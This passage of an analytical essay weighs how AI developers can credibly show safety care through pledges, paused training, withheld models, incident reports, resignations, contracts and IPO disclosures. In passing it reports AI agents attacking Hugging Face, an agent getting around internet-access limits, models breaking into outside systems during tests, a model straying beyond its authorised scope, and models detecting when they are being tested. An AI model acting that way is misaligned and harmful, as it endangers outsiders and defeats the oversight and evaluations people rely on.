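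This is a good argument against letting developers judge their own models, but a weaker one against pausing. Any rule with serious consequences creates the same temptation, and having someone else run the tests is another way to deal with it.

Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, accepts that Anthropic's reasoning makes sense on its own terms. But he thinks that where Anthropic writes that it "cannot" make certain commitments alone, "will not" would be more accurate. He concludes that voluntary commitments don't work, since even the company supposedly most committed to safety admits it will not keep them unconditionally.

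In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader argued that if competition is forcing Anthropic to give up good policies, it should loudly call for a coordinated pause. Responding to similar criticism, Karnofsky said he had seen very little political support for slowing AI down. Another participant defended the new policy as a way to encourage outside review and legislation, because Anthropic now has to publish its view of the risks and of what the whole industry would need to do.

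### Commitments at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI made its commitments depend on its rivals before Anthropic did. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer, which is easy if that developer has almost no safeguards.

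Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's clause because it doesn't require a rival to have released anything dangerous.

In July 2026, the expert panel behind the Future of Life Institute's index accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or dropping commitments to pause if their systems reached danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the panel called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Zhu's finding that most changes to frameworks weakened them supports the charge.

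Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. The charge also covers quite different changes. OpenAI's clause lets it weaken its safeguards under stated conditions, while Anthropic has already withdrawn a pledge.

The four accused companies also received the four highest grades in the same index. A company that never promised to pause cannot weaken its promise, so comparing revisions alone would favour companies that promised nothing. If critics criticise a weakened promise more harshly than a missing one, careful developers may respond by promising less.

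### Stretching a promise without revising it

A developer under pressure can also leave its framework unchanged and interpret it leniently. Gallagher describes several examples found by the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as "High" capability in cybersecurity. The company's safety framework appeared to require safeguards against the model acting on its own harmful goals. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust test for. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

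Google committed to testing any update that materially improves a model's performance. That same month, it released a new version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the underlying Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said that the earlier evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said that Google had done additional tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro.

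xAI had set a precise limit. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week after publishing this rule, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%, just inside the limit. That could be a real improvement, but it could also mean that xAI did only enough to pass.

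A watchdog reported these cases, and all three companies denied breaking their rules. Whether they did depends heavily on who interprets the rules. In each case the company decided what its own rule meant, and no independent body could settle the question before the release.

### What an open revision says about a developer

Whether Anthropic's revision was a breach depends on what the company had promised. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepts that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast".

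One commenter on the post wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In his view, a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of who promised what and who relied on it.

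The policy's text allowed the revision, so "breach" seems too strong a word for it. If employees described the policy as binding, though, people who relied on what they said have a fair complaint. "Correction" fits some of the changes. Karnofsky's point about pressure on test results concerns a flaw in the original design, and fixing that would be a correction. But Anthropic's main reason was competition, which is a reason to abandon even a well-designed commitment.

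A revision may also be evidence about how careful a developer is. Suppose that outsiders are initially 70% confident that a developer is careful. If 60% of careful developers would openly revise a pledge under this much pressure, compared with 90% of careless ones, the revision reduces their confidence to 61%. But careless developers may prefer to keep an impressive document and quietly interpret it more loosely. If only 30% of them would revise it openly, the same revision raises confidence to 82%.

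Some critics think the pledge never meant anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, wrote in a comment quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that others were wrong to trust it and should learn from that. A reader asked where he had called the policy empty before the change. Gallagher reports that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht did predict, in July 2024, that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that the investors and suppliers who pay for training would not accept safety commitments that reduced their returns, so even a company founded to promote safety would have to behave like one that only wanted profit.

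If Hermle and Leicht are right, almost any developer would have made the same revision, so it reveals little about Anthropic in particular. The remaining promises may reveal more. If Anthropic gains a clear lead with a highly capable model, its policy requires it to delay until it can make a strong case for safety. Delaying then would hurt Anthropic less than pausing in a close race, so failing to delay would be stronger evidence of carelessness than the February revision. But Anthropic itself decides whether it has a clear lead.

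## Which costly actions can show that a developer is careful

When a developer interprets its own promises, outsiders may learn more from its sacrifices than from its written promises. But a sacrifice is evidence of care only if a careless developer would have had good reason not to make it.

### When imitation stops paying

Suppose a signal costs a careful developer 10 per sale and a careless one 45. Buyers pay 100 to a developer that sends the signal and 60 to one that doesn't. Supply still costs the careful developer 85 and the careless one 50.

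| Profit per sale | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the signal | 100 − 85 − 10 = 5 | 100 − 50 − 45 = 5 |
| Doesn't send it | 60 − 85 = −25 | 60 − 50 = 10 |

Careless developers earn more without the signal and careful ones can't survive without it, so the two separate.

The result depends on the price *P* that buyers pay a developer they trust. Sending the signal brings either kind's total cost to 95. A careful developer can afford that if *P* is at least 95, and a careless one stays away if it would earn less than the 10 it gets without the signal. The signal therefore works when

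95 ≤ *P* < 105

A boom can push the price out of this range. If careful products become worth 110 to buyers, a careless developer earns 15 by passing for careful, so some start to send the signal too. The result is partial pooling at a price of 105, where about one in ten of the developers that send the signal is careless. Once careful products are worth more than about 124, all three careless developers in the original market of ten send the signal, and buyers learn nothing from it.

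A boom gives a careless developer a reason to imitate the signal only if it raises the premium for trust. If it raises the prices paid to trusted and untrusted developers equally, by 10, a careless developer earns 20 without the signal and 15 with it, so it still doesn't imitate. Some signals, such as delaying a release, also cost more in a boom, which makes them harder to fake but also harder for a careful developer to afford.

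Online hiring shows how a signal can stop being useful when anyone can send it. MIT IDE, a digital economy research group, describes gig-work platforms where workers could mark themselves as available for at least 30 hours a week. Employers found this useful at first, but eventually 88.6% of workers had marked themselves as available, however busy they were, and they accepted invitations barely more often than the rest. Weak candidates had less reason to "boost" an application, because they would still have to compete with better ones at an interview. Careless AI developers rarely face a similar check, because most customers never test a model's safety.

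Written evidence of care is also getting easier to produce. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of entrepreneurship and hiring, explains that generative AI greatly reduces the effort behind the signals that employers and investors rely on. A long, well-written safety document is probably weaker evidence of a developer's care than it was a few years ago.

### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes four kinds of costly signal. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender suffers political, reputational or financial harm if it backs down. This is looser than Spence's condition because it doesn't require the signal to cost a careless sender more than a careful one. The last column of the table uses invented numbers to show how each kind could or could not produce the costs of 10 and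 45 in the example.

| Kind | When the sender pays | AI example | How the costs could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | Breaking it costs 50. A careful developer has a 20% chance of doing so and a careless one 90% |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building large testing facilities | They don't, because both pay the same |
| Installment costs | Over time | Continuing checks on AI systems | Checks cost both 10, and a careless developer must also give up shortcuts worth 35 |
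| Reducible costs | At the start, but later conduct can recover some of it | Investing in models that are easier to interpret | Both pay 45, but a careful developer recovers 35 by using the tools to find faults |

Sunk costs are the weakest of the four on this test. In some markets a company can show quality by spending heavily at the start, because only a good product will bring customers back often enough to recover the money. That argument doesn't carry over well to AI safety, because customers may never find out whether a model was safe. A testing laboratory is better evidence if outsiders can also see how the developer uses it.

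Tying hands fails if a developer can rewrite its commitment before breaking it and so avoid most of the penalty, as the history of safety frameworks shows. Installment costs have the advantage that outsiders can see when a developer stops bearing them, but a careless developer could bear the first few, win customers' trust and then stop. If it continued, it would have to give up its shortcuts and would in effect have become careful.

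*Decoding Intentions* was mainly about governments, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently. It also notes that some signals are unintentional. Helen Toner, a co-author, sat on OpenAI's board when the study compared OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to delay Claude.

### Delayed and withheld models

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The CSET study counts the delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up revenue it could not recover. The loss may have been large, since Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) still credited ChatGPT with a first-mover advantage three years later.

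A delay costs careful and careless developers the same sales, so it can distinguish them only if the careful developer also values avoiding the harm it expects the delay to prevent. If the delay costs 45 in lost sales and a careful developer values the avoided harm at 35, its net cost is 10. A careless developer would lose the full 45, so it launches immediately.

Outsiders have to rule out other reasons for a delay before they can treat it as evidence of caution. A company loses little by delaying a product that isn't ready or that it lacks the computing power to offer to millions of people. When Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, it was a young company, and hardly anyone outside it could tell how well Claude would have sold. Most people learned about the delay only afterwards, which makes a marketing motive less likely but also means that the delay did little to signal caution at the time.

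Anthropic held back another model in 2026, much more publicly. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, the company released a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but said it did not intend to release the model to the public. Anthropic had concluded that the model was too good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It gave selected technology companies access so they could strengthen their defences before other developers caught up.

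Anthropic gave up sales to the public by withholding Mythos, but the decision also publicized how powerful the model was. A careless developer might do the same if the publicity and the business from selected partners were worth more than a general release. Fear of being sued over a cyberattack could also lead to the same decision. The best evidence that Anthropic acted from care would be a large loss of revenue that neither publicity nor lower legal risk could justify, but outsiders don't have the figures to check this.

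OpenAI's restraint in 2026 followed serious incidents. After its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, the Press Trust of India reported a further pause after an agent got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

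At the $1.2 billion a month assumed in the earlier example of a promise under pressure, two weeks of delay would cost about $550 million. The August pause probably cost less than that, because OpenAI stopped only some of its training and kept selling its existing models. A careless developer might well have paused too. OpenAI needed to find out what had gone wrong, and another attack could have led to lawsuits or new rules. An official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies.

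The same problem affects OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That defect endangers outsiders, but business customers would object to it too, and OpenAI could sell them GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Shelving the new model suggests that there were some risks OpenAI would not take to release a model, but a developer that cared only about its customers might have made the same choice.

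A pause before anything goes wrong would be better evidence than one after an incident, because a careless developer would have less reason to copy it. But outsiders would find it harder to verify, since they couldn't point to an event that made the pause necessary.

### Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms

In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic's contract, worth up to $200 million, ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop either limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that current AI is not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human.

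His statement listed the Pentagon's threats, which included ending the contract and labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that no American company had ever received. So when Anthropic made its decision, it knew roughly what it might lose by refusing. A loss is evidence that a company was willing to bear it only if the company saw it coming.

President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products the next day, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the label. Anthropic sued. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the losses that executives described in court filings:

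- The chief financial officer estimated that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, at a time when annual revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion.
- The head of public-sector sales expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual revenue from existing and expected defence contracts.
- One partner switched to a rival's model for a government project, which eliminated more than $100 million in expected revenue.
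- The dispute disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million.

Anthropic had a reason to give high estimates, because it was trying to persuade a judge that it would suffer serious harm. But several of the losses came from specific customers, which makes them more convincing than the overall forecast.

The refusal also brought in new users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that Claude reached first place in Apple's App Store that weekend and that its daily sign-ups had quadrupled since the start of the year. Lee (2026) found in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose 295% from one day to the next.

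Other factors also helped Claude. It had already climbed from 42nd place into the top ten after Anthropic's Super Bowl ads, which mocked OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Axios reports that several product launches had made Claude popular with businesses, and that some people leaving ChatGPT objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political committee supporting Trump.

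The refusal is fairly good evidence that Anthropic would accept a large loss to keep a commitment. A careless company could have refused for commercial reasons if the publicity was worth more than the lost contracts. That seems unlikely here, because the threats were explicit on 26 February while the reaction of app users was hard to predict, and many of the new users were on the free version.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Hegseth's move against Anthropic. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the deal contained the same core protections, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. If he is right, some of Anthropic's loss came from how the negotiations went rather than from the limits themselves. If the protections are weaker in practice, OpenAI sent much the same message without a similar loss. To tell which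 is true, outsiders would need to know the contract's full terms and how OpenAI enforces them.

The courts have disagreed about what the government was punishing. In August, federal judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). She noted that the government had continued to discuss working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*).

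In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The court found that this order followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its advocacy on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law applied to its conduct regardless of its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

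The final cost is still uncertain. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

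Even a very costly refusal is evidence only about the kind of care it involves. Anthropic's limits on what a customer could do with its models reveal little about how thoroughly it tests a model for dangerous abilities. Anthropic kept those limits under heavy pressure, but two days before the refusal, a revised safety policy had taken effect in which, because of competition, it dropped its unilateral pledge to pause.

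Amodei also claims in his statement that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This is the company's own figure. The decision is weaker evidence than the refusal because it also fitted Anthropic's campaign for export controls and could have improved the company's standing in Washington.

### Company structures that limit profit

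A developer can also try to show care by limiting how much its owners can earn. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

A cap on investors' returns costs them nothing unless the company is extremely successful. A careless founder who thinks such success unlikely therefore gives up little by adopting one at the start. The cap becomes expensive in a boom, when the company may reach it and investors have the most reason to want it removed. In 2025, OpenAI announced that it would replace its cap with ordinary shares. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

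Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the power to choose a majority of its directors. This arrangement could be a greater burden on a careless developer than on a careful one, because independent directors would be more likely to interfere. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust would give outsiders better evidence if it visibly overruled management on a decision worth a lot of money.

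### Reporting one's own incidents

A developer that reports an incident can lose customers and face lawsuits, so reporting seems like a good signal of care. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack in August.

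A disclosure is stronger evidence of care if the incident would otherwise have stayed hidden, because the developer took a risk it could have avoided. Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its involvement quiet for long. Careless developers could still imitate voluntary disclosure by reporting minor incidents and hiding serious ones, or by writing reports that mainly advertise how capable their models are.

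The larger problem is that the developer that reports the most incidents can look the least careful. Suppose that 50% of careful developers and 90% of careless ones have a serious incident each year. If careful developers notice and report all of their incidents and careless ones notice and report only a fifth, 50% of careful developers will publish a report each year, compared with 18% of careless ones.

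The table shows how confident an outsider should be that a developer is careful, starting from 70%.

| After one year | Outsider who knows how often each kind reports | Outsider who assumes that every incident comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports an incident | 87% | 56% |
| Developer reports nothing | 59% | 92% |

Better-informed outsiders see an incident report as a good sign about the developer, while less-informed ones see it as a bad sign. If most customers reason like the less-informed group, developers that report incidents lose business to those that stay silent. Developers then have a reason to look less hard for problems, because they can't be blamed for hiding an incident they never noticed.

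Even sympathetic readers can take a developer's disclosures as a bad sign. Zvi Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent reports on misbehaving models good, but he also takes them as a sign of big, deep problems. The reports may show both that these companies are more open than their rivals and that their models are still dangerous.

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage explains that companies worry about the commercial, legal and reputational harm from sharing too much, and that evidence of safety may expose private data or trade secrets. He suggests that companies could build trust by sharing information in stages, with each side responding to what the other reveals. If a law made every company report the same things, careful companies would no longer put themselves at a disadvantage by going first.

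### Employees who leave

Employees can see much of what developers hide, and their resignations are a signal the company doesn't control. Rosenstock distinguishes signals designed for a purpose from natural by-products of building AI. Resignations are by-products, which makes them harder for a company to fake.

A resignation is more credible if the employee gives something up by leaving. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. He left before his shares in the company had vested, according to NDTV. Someone who privately thought the company was safe would have had a strong financial reason to stay, though public attention or a new job can make up for part of the loss.

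David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI soon afterwards, was unusually well placed to judge its safety work. In the essay that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that he spent three and a half years at the company, led the drafting of its current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He agrees with others who left recently that AI companies are not nearly careful enough, and thinks rules and laws won't fix this without a change in culture.

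Robinson's main complaint is that AI companies rarely use the safety expertise of other industries. As far as he knows, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had experience making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wants developers to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, called the central criticism "substantial and correct" and described Robinson as sober and thoughtful. A current employee has less reason than an outside critic to exaggerate the company's failings, so Achiam's support makes Robinson's account more convincing.

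Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week. Firings are harder to interpret than resignations because the company makes the decision, and it may have had good reasons it can't discuss. The firings could still discourage other employees from raising concerns.

Counting resignations would be a poor way to compare developers, for much the same reason as counting incident reports. A company that hires many people who worry about AI will probably lose more of them in protest than one that never hired any. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic works much harder than other companies to maintain a safety culture, yet it lost Coxon. Robinson's criticism also applies to much of the industry, so it supports the claim that developers in general take too little care more strongly than the claim that OpenAI takes less care than its rivals.

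Specific claims from employees are more useful than their departures alone. A former employee might say that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run or showed outside testers a different model from the one it released, and an investigator could check either claim. Brundage proposes paying people who report false safety claims, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. He warns that the payments must not encourage people to invent misconduct or leak sensitive technology. If the system worked, few people would collect a reward, because developers would expect to get caught and so would make fewer false claims.

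## How customers, investors and insurers can screen for safety

Customers, investors and insurers can ask a developer for evidence of safety before they agree to a deal, because the developer wants their money or insurance cover. They don't have to wait for an employee to decide to speak out. But each looks mainly for risks that would harm its own interests.

| | Customer | Investor | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
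| Wants | A product that works and causes it no trouble | A return on its money | Premiums that exceed claims |
| Can observe | Everyday performance and any test results it obtains | Accounts, contracts and managers' answers | Applications, inspections and claims from many companies |
| Can demand | Compensation, a right to test, a right to leave | Conditions on funding, a say in control, accurate disclosure | Higher premiums, exclusions, required safeguards |
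| Interest stops | Where the harm falls on strangers | Where losses exceed its stake | Where losses exceed the policy's limit |

### An experiment with hidden quality

*When Life Gives You AI*, by Alexander Erlei and colleagues, tested how well customers choose when they can't see quality. The researchers recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine, whether to approve a loan or whether a photograph showed skin cancer. Participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and a correct answer earned 30 coins. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, or lemons, 15%. The ten systems changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

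Groups faced ten systems, of which three, six or nine were lemons. Half of these groups saw only the systems' names, and the other half also saw each system's accuracy in tests. All the good systems had high test scores, but so did a third of the lemons, because a system can do well in a test and badly in use. A final group faced nine lemons and could see exactly which system was good.

Participants without scores learned little, even though they found out after each decision whether it was right. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. As a result, they delegated too rarely in the best market and too often in the worst.

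Test scores helped people choose better systems but didn't change how often they delegated. The last column shows how many more coins participants with scores earned than those without, out of a possible 300 over ten decisions.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a randomly chosen system is good | Chance that a high-scoring system is good | Extra coins earned with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
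| 3 | 70% | 87.5% | 36 |
| 6 | 40% | 67% | 24 |
| 9 | 10% | 25% | 8 (not significant) |

Participants who had the systems' scores did almost as well with six lemons as with three. With nine lemons, even someone who always picked a high-scoring system would get a lemon three times out of four. Partial information therefore helps customers least when most sellers are careless and the risk of choosing badly is highest.

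Even with full information, people underused good systems. Participants who could identify the good system delegated only 58% of their decisions to it, and earned about 147 fewer coins than they would have by delegating everything. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. If real customers behave the same way, a developer that proves its quality may still win fewer sales than it deserves.

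The experiment concerns ordinary quality, not catastrophic risk, because participants suffered the consequences of their own mistakes and saw each one immediately. Prices were fixed and no real companies were selling, so the experiment could not show good sellers leaving the market.

In theory, sellers could disclose their quality without any rule requiring it. If buyers can check quality and showing it costs nothing, the best seller reveals its quality, and buyers then think less of everyone who stays silent. This gives the next-best seller a reason to reveal its quality too, and so on until only the worst is silent. Researchers note that in practice sellers often reveal favourable facts and withhold the rest. AI developers can easily do this by publishing impressive results on one safety test and leaving out another.

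### Safety spending in a supply chain

Many customers use a developer's model to build products they sell. Tsoy models one developer that supplies several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use its model in their chatbots. The developer first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each company, and the companies decide how much further safety training to do and how much to sell.

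Accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, raise a company's costs. Its cost per sale is

*c* = *a* + *b*/*S*^*β*

Here *S* is the total amount of effective safety training behind the product, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how expensive accidents are and *β* how quickly training reduces them. If a company does any safety training of its own, it continues until

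*S* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*))

where *λ* is the price of a unit of training and *A* is how much profit the company loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit.

Competition increases *A* because a company with lower costs takes sales from its rivals, which is a gain for the company but not for the industry. If five companies sell fairly similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical) and *β* is 1, then by Tsoy's formulas each company has 53% more safety training behind its product than would maximise the industry's joint profit.

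Adding competitors doesn't always make products safer. On the same assumptions, five companies each choose about 17% less safety training than two would, because competition also shrinks each company's sales. That amount is about 3% below the level that is best for companies and consumers together, on a measure that doesn't directly count harm to consumers from accidents.

The developer has weaker incentives because the companies don't pay it the full value of its safety work. Suppose that it charges subscriptions, that it has the same bargaining power as each customer, and that its training becomes less useful to customers at a moderate rate (Tsoy's transfer parameter is 0.5). It then does only about a quarter of the safety training that would maximise joint profit.

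The model gives some reason to expect business customers to pay to reduce everyday accidents. But it assumes that these customers bear the cost of accidents and that everyone can see how much safety training the developer has done. Tsoy also assumes a single developer and identical customers, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The result therefore applies best to mistakes that embarrass a business customer, such as a travel agency, and hardly applies to mistakes that endanger people who have no dealings with that business.

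### What buyers put in contracts

A buyer that can't tell how safe an AI system is can ask the developer to pay if something goes wrong. Anthropic discloses uncapped indemnities in its share prospectus, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). These are promises to cover another party's losses with no upper limit.

An indemnity can work as a costly signal because a careless developer should expect to pay out more often. In the running example, only careful developers would offer one if its average cost per sale is more than 40 for a careless developer and less than 15 for a careful one.

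An indemnity helps customers screen out careless developers only if those developers would be able to pay it. A start-up with $20 million can promise unlimited compensation and still lose no more than it has. An indemnity also covers only losses that the customer can trace to the model, and it usually does little for outsiders unless they have a claim against the customer.

A customer that provides a large share of a developer's revenue could probably insist on running its own tests before renewing. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, without long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Small customers can't insist on this, and each has little reason to pay for a test whose results would help all the others.

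The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic treats individual users as a way into workplaces, since people who like Claude persuade their employers to adopt it. Those users know whether Claude is helpful but have no special knowledge of whether it is safe, which is another problem with relying on customers to push for care.

Government buyers could reward careful developers when they award contracts, but they can also penalise them, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic now warns investors that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could lead to unfavourable treatment in government procurement, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report based on Politico's coverage. A buyer that prefers suppliers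 with fewer limits favours developers that are less careful about how customers use their models.

### What investors check

Investors can ask a developer for documents that customers never see. In due diligence before investing, they can examine contracts, question managers and look for lawsuits. They can also invest in stages, ask for a board seat or make funding depend on an outside safety review. Some investors check more thoroughly than others, and investors tend to check less during a boom.

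Much of this work concerns money and control. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, scored the company's governance at 8.0 and said the prospectus could change that score to anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5. PitchBook wanted to know whether the founders would have control and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its role. The answers affect whether Anthropic can keep a safety promise under pressure from shareholders, but not whether it tests its models well.

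Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's prospectus gave the founders one special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The company's trust can elect a majority of the directors, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. Public shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic either to cut corners or to be careful.

Anthropic's financial commitments may put more pressure on it than shareholders' votes do. The New Republic puts the company's commitments for computing capacity at $475 billion over the next decade, most of which it can't cancel. That averages about $4 billion a month. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a warning in the prospectus that many of these costs are fixed while revenue depends on use, so slower growth could strain the company's cash and raise the risk of default. A long pause in releases could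 cause such a slowdown.

By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and expected about $79 billion more from selling shares. Together these would cover more than four years of the average computing bill. Raising money can therefore make a pause more affordable, if the company doesn't commit the new money to faster growth.

### Statements in a prospectus

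A company that offers shares to the American public must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, which includes the prospectus. Buyers can sue if it misstates a material fact or misleads by omitting one. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care, so they also have reason to check what the company says.

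This can make a lie far more expensive than one in a safety framework. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83. If a false statement came to light and the price fell to $50 as a result, the loss would be $33 a share, or about $32 billion. By comparison, the maximum fine under California's frontier AI law is $1 million per violation.

The threat of a lawsuit should therefore deter a developer from claiming, for example, that it ran a safety test it had skipped. The threat is much less useful for promises about the future, because a company can protect itself by warning that things may turn out differently. Anthropic's prospectus contains many such warnings, including "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose," which is quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The company's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI for the benefit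 of humanity.

The filing does contain some unusually frank admissions. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* that models may detect when Anthropic is testing them, which significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. NDTV Profit adds that Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. If that is right, even an honest developer can't fully disclose how safe its models are, because it doesn't fully know.

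Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used about 38 pages when it went public in June. This difference doesn't show that Anthropic is more dangerous or more honest, because SpaceX also makes rockets and a long list of warnings partly protects the company that writes it.

Anthropic told investors less about what it does to reduce the risks. Wang and Soni found no figure for safety spending in the draft they reviewed. Anthropic had said separately that safety work received about 6% of its research computing power in one week it sampled in July. Investors could compare developers' safety spending if every developer published an audited annual figure using the same definition, although a developer could spend a lot on safety ineffectively.

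Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. He points out that the prospectus grew out of railway manias, and he wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. His objection reflects a real limit of securities law, under which a danger to outsiders counts as material only if it could also affect the shares, for example through lawsuits or new rules.

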